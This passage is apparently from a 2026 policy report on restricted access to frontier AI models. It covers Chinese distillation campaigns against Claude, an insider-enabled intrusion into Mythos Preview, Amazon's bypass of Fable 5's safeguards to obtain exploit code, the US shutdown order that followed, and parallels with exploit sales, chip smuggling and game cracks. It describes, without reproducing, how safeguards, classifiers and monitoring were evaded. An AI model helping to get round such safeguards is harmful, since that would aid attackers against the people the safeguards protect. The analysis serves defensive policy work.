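The US government has repeatedly supported the developers' accusations. In a memorandum of 23 April 2026, the White House accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its new Kimi K3 model, according to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu and says the Chinese government was probably aware of their activities.

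Penalties have been slower to arrive. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. A House committee approved the bill on 22 April, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost about $35 million up to 2031. Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). Another bill, introduced in October with support from both parties, would only produce federal guidance on defending against distillation, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

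The government could also use the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that US exporters may not supply with controlled technology without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that listings for covert distillation would be "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In November, the Commerce Department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba to the list, but over the suspected diversion of chips to China, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

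Zhipu's case gives some reason to doubt that putting the other companies on the Entity List would deter them. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and about 17 months later Zhipu was running a distillation campaign against Claude. A company that has already lost legal access to US technology has less to lose from being caught.

Just Security argues that technical defences alone can't change the incentives, because companies that successfully copy a model face almost no legal or commercial consequences. In the earlier formula, the expected penalty *q* · *S* is close to zero. The article therefore recommends first adding these companies to the Entity List, then, if the copying continues, imposing sanctions that would cut them off from US business altogether. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical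 minerals. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the US government's spring plans would worry Chinese developers much.

### Is it theft, and how much did it help?

On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson accused the US government of double standards, threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies, and said some US companies had disclosed that they distil Chinese models.

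The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that it is legitimate in itself. Anthropic objects to companies distilling its models without permission and using fake identities and stolen payment cards to get access. The comparison with US companies that distil Chinese models is fairly weak, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, so nobody needs a fake account to study them.

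US law doesn't clearly treat distillation as theft. Export controls don't cover it, and courts haven't settled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. Just Security thinks the US law against unauthorised computer access applies more directly, since the companies used fraudulent credentials, but prosecutors would struggle to reach defendants in China. The Center for Data Innovation, a US think tank, agrees that existing laws are probably insufficient, but wants the House bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

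Many observers had little sympathy for Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that the company had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over claims that it downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement may weaken Anthropic's moral case, but it is irrelevant to whether the company's restrictions kept rivals out.

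Anthropic's commercial interest matters more in judging how far to trust its account. It used the February disclosure to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back its competitors. It also argued that Chinese developers' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and so didn't show that the existing controls had failed. In June, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) asked how well the company could defend its lead as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Such a company also has a reason to play down copying, because investors may pay less for a product that rivals can imitate. The accounts from OpenAI, Google and the US government make it very likely that large campaigns took place, although all these sources are on the same side of the dispute.

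The evidence is much weaker on how much the copying helped. The US security agencies call distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, and they consider DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of copied data. But the dates in their advisory conflict. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, yet R1 came out in early 2025 and neither American model was on sale until August 2025 or later.

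EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector. The number of exchanges can't show this, because their value depends on what the company asked and how well it used the answers. Chinese developers also do their own research. For example, Zhipu says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times its size.

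A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind as improved defences cut off their supply of answers. If they do, copying probably mattered a great deal. Zhipu's delay is weak evidence that it did, but the simultaneous loss of chips will make any such result hard to interpret.

### Were dangerous capabilities copied?

Most of the known campaigns targeted commercially valuable skills such as programming, reasoning and software tool use. Zhipu's is the main exception. Its researchers turned public collections of software flaws into hacking exercises and had another US developer's leading model solve them, while Claude Opus 4.6 mostly graded the answers. Anthropic doesn't say how much this improved GLM-5.3, so the campaign is good evidence that Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills, but not that it succeeded.

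A rival might also acquire dangerous skills without asking the model about them. Anthropic says its research found that a model distilled from a leading one can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. This is plausible, since finding a software flaw depends heavily on general programming and reasoning ability. If the effect is large, classifiers that block only dangerous requests would protect much less than they seem to. But Anthropic gave no measurements with the claim, so the size of the effect is unknown.

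A distilled model learns skills from the original model's answers without getting its safeguards, so the new model's developer decides whether to add refusals or classifiers. Several of the companies publish their weights, so a criminal could run the models without an account or any monitoring. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers and found that models built partly by distilling Western ones are used in military and public security work.

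Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. Vetted access may have kept rivals out, or rivals may have been satisfied with models that anyone in a permitted country could buy. It is less clear whether rivals distilled Fable 5, the public model closest to Mythos. The US agencies say that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but according to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus models. Fable 5 had been on sale for about six weeks when the White House made its accusation, so Moonshot would have had to collect the data and train on it very quickly.

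The defences against distillation are unlikely to stop an extortionist who wants help with one break-in. They depend largely on spotting huge volumes of similar requests, which a rival can't easily avoid sending because a model needs many examples to learn from. The extortionist may need only a few hundred answers, and the requests for them could pass for an ordinary customer's.

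## Two failures of restricted access in 2026

Most of the known copying campaigns targeted models that anyone in a permitted country could buy, but in April 2026, outsiders got access to a model that Anthropic had not put on sale. Two months later, Amazon reported a bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with an order that took the model offline worldwide.

### Outsiders in Mythos Preview

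Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and restricted it to the organisations in Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using the model on the day it was announced. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access was almost certainly real.

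The members share a chat channel for finding out about unreleased AI models. One of them reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor, and this person's access gave the group part of what it needed. The rest came from common research tools and information leaked from another company. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), a briefing from a security research firm, calls the techniques ordinary and well known.

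The group said its motive was curiosity. It used Mythos Preview regularly, but not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) notes that the group still had access when Bloomberg published the story. The unauthorised use therefore lasted at least 14 days.

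Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. The company doesn't appear to have published the outcome, so it is still unclear how many people used the model, when they lost access and whether Anthropic had noticed them before Bloomberg called.

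The Next Web considers the incident a failure of the vendor's security as much as of Anthropic's control over its model. The division of blame may matter for deciding who should fix the problem, but an attacker can use whichever entrance is least protected.

### What a group with money could have done

This group looks like hobbyists on RAND's scale, except that it had an insider. None of the reports mentions a payment. A crime syndicate with a $1 million budget could offer a contractor's employee several years' pay for the same help. The syndicate would have to find someone willing, and anyone it approached might report the offer, but it would have many people to choose from.

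David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". The earlier formula for repeated attempts partly supports his claim. If 3,000 people have access and each independently has a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. The 0.1% is invented, but the chance of a leak rises with every organisation that joins.

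Lindner went further and said that if a random online forum had got in, China already had too. This is an opinion, and it doesn't follow from the incident. The forum happened to have a member in the right job, and a foreign intelligence service may or may not have had someone in such a job.

Two weeks would have been long enough to do serious damage. At the speed of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the UK institute's test, an attacker could make about 21 consecutive attempts to break into a network in that time, and many more by running several at once. This is only a rough guide to what the group could have done with Mythos Preview, because that model is older and comes from a different company.

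However, a criminal might not have kept the access for two weeks. The group's harmless requests gave anyone monitoring the model little reason for suspicion, whereas attacks on real companies might have stood out. The incident is good evidence that an outsider could get into the programme cheaply, but it is almost no evidence of whether Anthropic would have caught someone who used Mythos Preview to commit crimes.

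### Disagreements over the approved list

Anthropic also had trouble with the organisations it chose to give access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the company gave the US government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that were to receive Mythos. The government approved the list, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more.

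One of the additions was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked it to. Other news outlets named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. Nobody has published evidence that the company misused the model.

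The dispute damaged the government's trust in Anthropic's vetting. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way to get information the safeguards should have withheld.

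Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly reported the bypass to the company. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios.

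On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company didn't do so, and at 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

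The two sides disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic's side says the government gave no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei argued on several calls that the bypass was narrow. That would explain why he saw no need to withdraw the model.

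A ban on foreigners would have been hard to enforce even if Anthropic could have asked every customer for a passport. Resellers already recruit people to pass identity checks for others, and an American's account works for anyone who has the password. Switching the models off for everyone avoided this problem but also cut off all the legitimate customers. Approved defenders lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, though the order did not cover the older Mythos Preview.

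### The retest and the new classifier

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, then tested whether weaker models could do the same.

Anthropic reports that many other models could find the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. All eight of the other models it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. Kimi K2.7 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot, so a US order against Anthropic could not keep it from anyone in China.

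If these results are right, the bypass was worth almost nothing to a criminal, who could have used a weaker model instead.

The retest has two weaknesses. Anthropic ran it while trying to get its product back on sale, and gave no success rates or costs for the weaker models. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, reached a similar conclusion after reading Amazon's report, although Anthropic had shared the report with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings and that the model had done what defenders need it to do.

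The other weakness is that the flaws were easy. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, described the flaws in the demonstration Anthropic had seen as minor and previously known. A test on easy flaws can't show whether the same technique would have unlocked help with harder ones that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to a Mythos-class model, but its account doesn't describe any attempt to use the technique on harder targets.

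Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. A persistent user would eventually get through, but Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and the many blocked requests would give it a good reason to look at the account. A more serious limitation is that the 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported and doesn't predict how the classifier would perform against a new one.

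The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. The increase may have been temporary, since by September Fable 5.1 was blocking fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch.

The fix came no more than 18 days after the order. In the earlier invented example, the seller with 100 buyers broke even in about the same time, two and a half weeks. If the bypass had been valuable and Fable 5 had stayed on sale, a fix at that speed might have come slightly too late to prevent someone from making a profit by selling the bypass.

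### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

US officials considered Mythos-class models more dangerous than anything else on the market, so a bypass of Fable 5 worried them more than a bypass of another model would. One official made an argument from the time standard, telling Axios that any model at this level would have to go through the administration first so that the government could make sure its national security systems were protected.

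Officials also thought Anthropic had been careless. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the bypass as isolated.

The most serious allegation has the least evidence. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. According to Nolan, Semafor could not establish how officials had reached this view. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

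Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Yet according to Anthropic, that centre's researchers thought the safeguards were extraordinarily strong even before the new classifier. The centre could still have judged the model too risky, because even a small chance of a bypass matters if the model can do enough damage. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether it reasoned this way.

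Anthropic replied that a narrow bypass should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every safeguard in the industry can fail in specific circumstances, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

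The published tests support Anthropic on the facts. A rule requiring a recall after any bypass would have applied to every system that the UK institute tested in 2025.

The officials instead wanted to apply a stricter standard to the most capable models, which at the time meant only Anthropic's. Anthropic's argument is weaker against this position, since it is reasonable to demand more of a product that could do more harm, but it is still a good argument against demanding perfection. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. A government that enforced such a standard would in effect ban public sale of the most capable models.

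The order may also discourage people from reporting bypasses. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned that it could make AI developers less open with the government about their models. Amazon's report led to a shutdown that hurt a company it had invested in, so whoever finds the next bypass may hesitate to report it. Developers fix bypasses sooner when people report them, so fewer reports would give attackers more time.

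### How the order ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by 16 June. Ten days later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

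In return for a less contentious relationship with the government, Anthropic promised it earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to grade jailbreaks. Other developers seem to have taken notice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June another company released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

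### Is access to a model an export?

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

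The letter relied on two legal powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that the department used the second power, which concerns specific countries, to restrict people from all countries.

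The main legal question is whether a company exports anything when a foreign customer sends a request to a model on its servers. The customer receives an answer but never sees the weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the bureau lacked that power.

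Harvard Law Review expects the department to argue that access to a model amounts to a transfer because a rival can use the model's answers to copy its abilities. It rejects this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but under the rules, showing that version to a foreigner in the United States isn't an export.

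The copying campaigns make the department's argument stronger in practice than this comparison suggests. However, because copying a model takes an enormous number of requests, the campaigns might justify controls on bulk access but are a poor reason to treat a single question from a Canadian programmer as an export.

No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming the order had done it "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government can therefore still threaten to use this power. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools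 at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for new models.

That uncertainty also affects foreign defenders. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that users in allied countries can lose access to a leading model overnight if the US government wishes. Criminals using open-weight models don't face this risk, but a hospital or bank that relies on a restricted model to find its software flaws has to plan for it.

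### Different failures, different remedies

In April, the restriction on who could use the model failed. The outsiders gained access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell, but as far as anyone knows they did nothing harmful with it. In June, the restriction on what users could obtain failed slightly. These users were legitimate customers, and they got help that several other models would have given them.

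The April incident was potentially the more serious failure, but it drew the milder response. Anthropic investigated it, and the government took no public action, while the June bypass led to a worldwide shutdown. The number of people involved might justify the difference, since a contractor's access can serve a small group, while anyone with an account could have tried a published bypass of Fable 5. The government's growing distrust of Anthropic probably mattered as well.

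Fixing one problem would have done little to fix the other. Anthropic could retrain a classifier to block Amazon's technique, but no classifier can detect that an unauthorized person is using an approved account if the requests look normal. Stricter checks on contractors might have stopped the forum group, but would not have affected a bypass available to ordinary customers.

Nobody has reported that a profit-seeking attacker took part in either incident. Both became public because the people involved chose to disclose them. The forum group showed Bloomberg what it had, and Amazon told Anthropic and the government. An extortion gang that found a similar way in would try to keep it secret for as long as the access was making money.

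## The record of other controlled goods: exploits, AI chips and copy protection

Nobody has publicly documented a criminal bribing an insider for access to an AI model restricted to vetted users, but buyers have paid for other restricted goods. Companies and governments have tried for years to stop hostile states from getting secret exploits, China from getting advanced AI chips, and people from playing computer games they haven't bought. Court papers and studies show roughly how much got through and what it cost.

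### The manager who sold exploits

Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the US government and selected allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises itself as a reseller to customers including the Russian government. The US Department of Justice announced his sentence in February 2026 in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

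The broker paid Williams far less than the $35 million he admitted his thefts cost his employer. Lawfare reported that he made $1.3 million, the amount the court ordered him to forfeit, while the US attorney said he had sold the material for "up to $4 million". The higher figure may include money he never collected, since his contracts with the broker promised further payments for technical support. On these figures, each component sold for about $160,000 to $500,000, and the total price was about 4% to 11% of his employer's loss.

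An insider can sell so cheaply because he didn't pay to develop the product and only needs a price that makes the risk worthwhile. A company that guards something worth $35 million therefore can't assume that an attacker needs anything like that much to get it. At the lower price, a crime syndicate with RAND's $1 million budget could have bought six of the eight components, although Williams might have refused to deal with a gang or charged it more. Such a bribe costs far more than the cheapest jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests, but the buyer gets a professional product.

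The $35 million doesn't measure the harm to anyone else. The US attorney said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, but the department didn't say in its announcement whether anyone used the tools. Prosecutors also have a reason to stress how dangerous the stolen goods were.

Besides the prison term, Williams lost a house, cryptocurrency, watches and jewellery, and the court set a hearing on whether he should also compensate the victims. If he considered all this as bad as losing $10 million, a 13% chance of punishment would have cancelled out the $1.3 million. He presumably thought his chance of getting caught was lower than that, or didn't weigh the risk so carefully, and three years of successful sales wouldn't have made him more cautious.

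A vetted-access programme that examined Williams's employer and career would probably have approved both. He had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before joining one of the companies that became Trenchant, so he had presumably passed government security checks.

Trenchant's restriction failed the exclusion standard. It almost certainly failed the cost standard too, because a broker would be unlikely to keep buying exploits for three years unless it expected to resell them at a profit. The time standard barely applies, because Trenchant was not holding its exploits back until defenders were ready. A company that sells exploits wants the flaws to stay open, since an exploit stops working when the software's maker fixes the flaw. There was therefore no date after which a leak would have been harmless.

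This is one case, and it became public because investigators caught the seller. It shows that a trusted insider may sell for little money, but not how many insiders would sell.

### Chips that reached China anyway

The US government requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China, but smugglers have moved very large quantities there. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* described an alleged scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from a US manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, pretending they were for its own use. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The department does not say how much of the $2.5 billion worth reached China in total.

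The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. One of the three, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). According to the indictment, he also helped stage replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, after the real servers had gone. Another defendant, Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

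Some well-funded buyers fail to get the chips. Within two weeks of that indictment, prosecutors charged three other people with trying to get millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand (the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*). Nvidia, which designs most of the restricted chips and has an interest in showing that its checks work, said in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the would-be smugglers had not passed its checks and got no chips from it.

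Estimates of how many AI chips have been smuggled vary widely. The US think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates a total of between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" up to the end of 2025, a unit that converts different chips into the computing power of Nvidia's H100. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 in indictments and investigative reporting alone.

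Customs records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Differences in how the two countries classify goods might explain part of the gap, but smuggling could plausibly explain most of it.

The smugglers' profit depends on how much Chinese buyers pay above the normal price, a premium that the Justice Department's announcement doesn't give. If the premium were 10%, the $510 million of servers would have earned the smugglers about $51 million in a few weeks, before expenses. But unlike a jailbreak seller, who has no stock to lose, a smuggler who pays for the servers in advance loses the whole value of any shipment that inspectors seize. At a 10% premium, at least 91% of the goods must arrive for the smuggler to break even; at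 a 50% premium, 67% must. Seizing one shipment in ten could therefore stop the trade if the premium is low.

Despite the smuggling, the controls seem to have limited China's supply. Two ChinaTalk researchers estimated China's total computing power, one by adding up chips and the other by working out how much its AI industry needs, and got 2.7 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents (ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). They acknowledge that both estimates could be wrong and agree by coincidence. If they are right, smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the total, based on Epoch AI's median estimate, and the rest came from legal imports, domestic production and foreign cloud services.

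China's own chips are a poor substitute for Nvidia's. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, and in 2025 Epoch AI judged the domestic chips insufficient for training the largest models, partly because many were defective and partly because the supply was divided among many developers. Chinese companies would have had little reason to rely on these chips if they could have smuggled in as many Nvidia chips as they wanted. In late 2026, Moonshot expected much longer gaps between its major models if it lost its computing power abroad, which also suggests that it couldn't easily replace that power with smuggled chips. But the size of the controls' effect is uncertain, because nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without them.

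The chip controls failed the exclusion standard hundreds of thousands of times. They also failed the cost standard for the smugglers who delivered and got paid. They did better on the time standard, because they appear to have slowed Chinese developers, but the US government has never set a date by which the delay would have served its purpose.

Restrictions that only partly work are more useful for chips than they would be for hacking help. A developer that can get only a third of the chips it wants has to train fewer or smaller models, but an extortionist whose jailbreak works on only a third of requests can easily retry the others until they work.

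### Games that need protection for twelve weeks

Game publishers use copy protection to stop people from playing games they haven't bought. The best-known product for personal computers, Denuvo, makes it harder to produce a working pirate copy. Pirates call a version with the protection removed a "crack".

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, measured how much money this protection saves. According to heise online's *Games*, he studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Some were cracked almost immediately and others much later, so he could compare the revenue of cracked games with that of similar games that were still uncracked.

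Such a comparison would be misleading if pirates cracked the most popular games first. Volckmann therefore checked whether a game's features predicted how quickly it was cracked, and found that price and user ratings did not. He could then treat the timing as roughly random and attribute the lost revenue to the crack. TechSpot adds the condition that pirates had to be interested in the game, so the results may apply less to games that nobody tried to crack.

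App2Top gives the losses by when the game was cracked. The last column applies these losses to a hypothetical game that would have earned $10 million if it had not been cracked.

| When pirates cracked the game | Share of total revenue lost | Loss on a $10 million game |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% | $2 million |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% | $500,000 |
| Twelve weeks after release | Nearly zero | Nearly zero |

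Each extra week of protection saves an average of 2.5% of a game's total revenue during the first six weeks after release, and about 0.8% during the next six. Most sales happen soon after release, so a later crack prevents few sales. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* reports that Volckmann saw little justification for keeping Denuvo longer than three months, especially since many players dislike it and it can cause technical problems. Ubisoft, Electronic Arts and other large publishers already remove it some months after launch.

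Denuvo is the clearest case of a restriction that can succeed without achieving exclusion. A game that went uncracked for twelve weeks met the time standard even if it was cracked later, because by then the publisher had made nearly all the money that the protection could save. The cost standard is harder to apply because crackers often give their work away. There may be no income to compare with their effort, and the earlier profit formula would have predicted far fewer cracks than there were.

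Denuvo's protection has since become much weaker. Craig reports in *Denuvo reportedly adds mandatory 14-day online checks after pirates bypass single-player game* that pirates announced a general bypass in late 2025, and that cracked versions began to appear sooner after release, sometimes on the same day. In May 2026 a Lego Batman game became the first Denuvo game that year to be cracked on its release day (Flores, 2026, *Lego Batman Is The First Day One Denuvo Game Cracked In 2026*). Tom's Hardware later reported that pirates had cracked every single-player game that used Denuvo, and that a pirated Assassin's Creed game had leaked before it went on sale.

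If Volckmann's estimates still apply, a crack on the first day leaves the publisher with almost none of the benefit it paid for. The decline was also sudden, and years of fairly good results had given publishers little warning. Earlier cracks had usually threatened one game at a time, but a general bypass threatened many at once, much as a universal jailbreak unblocks many tasks.

In September 2026 Denuvo sued a cracker known as voices38 over 26 games, though it couldn't name the person. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that voices38 has released more cracks since Denuvo drew up its list of games, and responded to the lawsuit by writing, "Everything will continue as normal."

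### How far the comparisons apply to AI

Exploits, chips and games each resemble restricted AI in some respects, but the owner of each has a different chance of noticing a leak and ending it:

| Good | Can the owner tell that some is missing? | Can the recipient copy it? | Can the owner stop its use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Not easily, because the owner still has the original | Yes | Only by getting the flaw fixed, which also ruins the owner's product |
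| AI chip | Yes, by inspecting the real chips | No | Rarely, once it is abroad |
| Computer game | Cracks are usually public | Yes | Not once a crack is circulating |
| Access to a hosted model | The developer sees every request, but not who sent it | The password or jailbreak, but not the model | Yes, by closing the account or fixing the jailbreak |
| Model weights | Not easily | Yes | No |

A hosted model's main advantage, shown in the last column, is that its developer can block a bypass after people have started using it. When Anthropic retrained its classifier in June, the technique Amazon had reported stopped working for nearly everyone, including anyone who might have bought it. Denuvo can't do this to a cracked game on someone's computer. It has reportedly responded to the general bypass by making some games check in with a server every 14 days. That gives the publisher some of the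 control an AI developer has, but most of the game is still on the player's computer, where pirates can study and change it. An AI developer keeps the whole model on its own servers, so its restriction should be considerably harder to remove.

The advantage disappears if nobody notices the misuse, because an AI developer can revoke access within minutes but must first know which account to close. Williams sold exploits for three years. The outsiders who got into Mythos Preview used it for at least two weeks, even though every request went through Anthropic's systems or those of its partners.

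Counting has similar limits. Chips are among the easiest restricted goods to count, yet the Super Micro defendants allegedly passed off replicas as real ones. AI developers count requests automatically, which should be more reliable than inspecting a warehouse. But the records alone don't show which requests belong to the same campaign. That may be partly why Anthropic's count of Alibaba's copying rose fivefold between June and September.

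Each comparison is therefore most useful for a particular kind of attack. Williams's case is a good guide to what it might cost to bribe someone for model weights, since weights, like exploits, can be copied without anything going missing. Chip smuggling resembles distillation and resale, where buyers need large volumes and a partial restriction can still slow them down. Game cracks are closest to published jailbreaks, where thousands of people can use one person's work for free.

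People who buy smuggled chips or download cracked games also aren't much like a ransomware gang, which might earn $1 million from a single victim. The chip buyers are mostly companies with ordinary commercial plans, and the downloaders want to save the price of a game. Exploit buyers are more similar to the gang, but the broker's customers included a government, which may value an exploit for espionage at far more than a criminal could earn with it.

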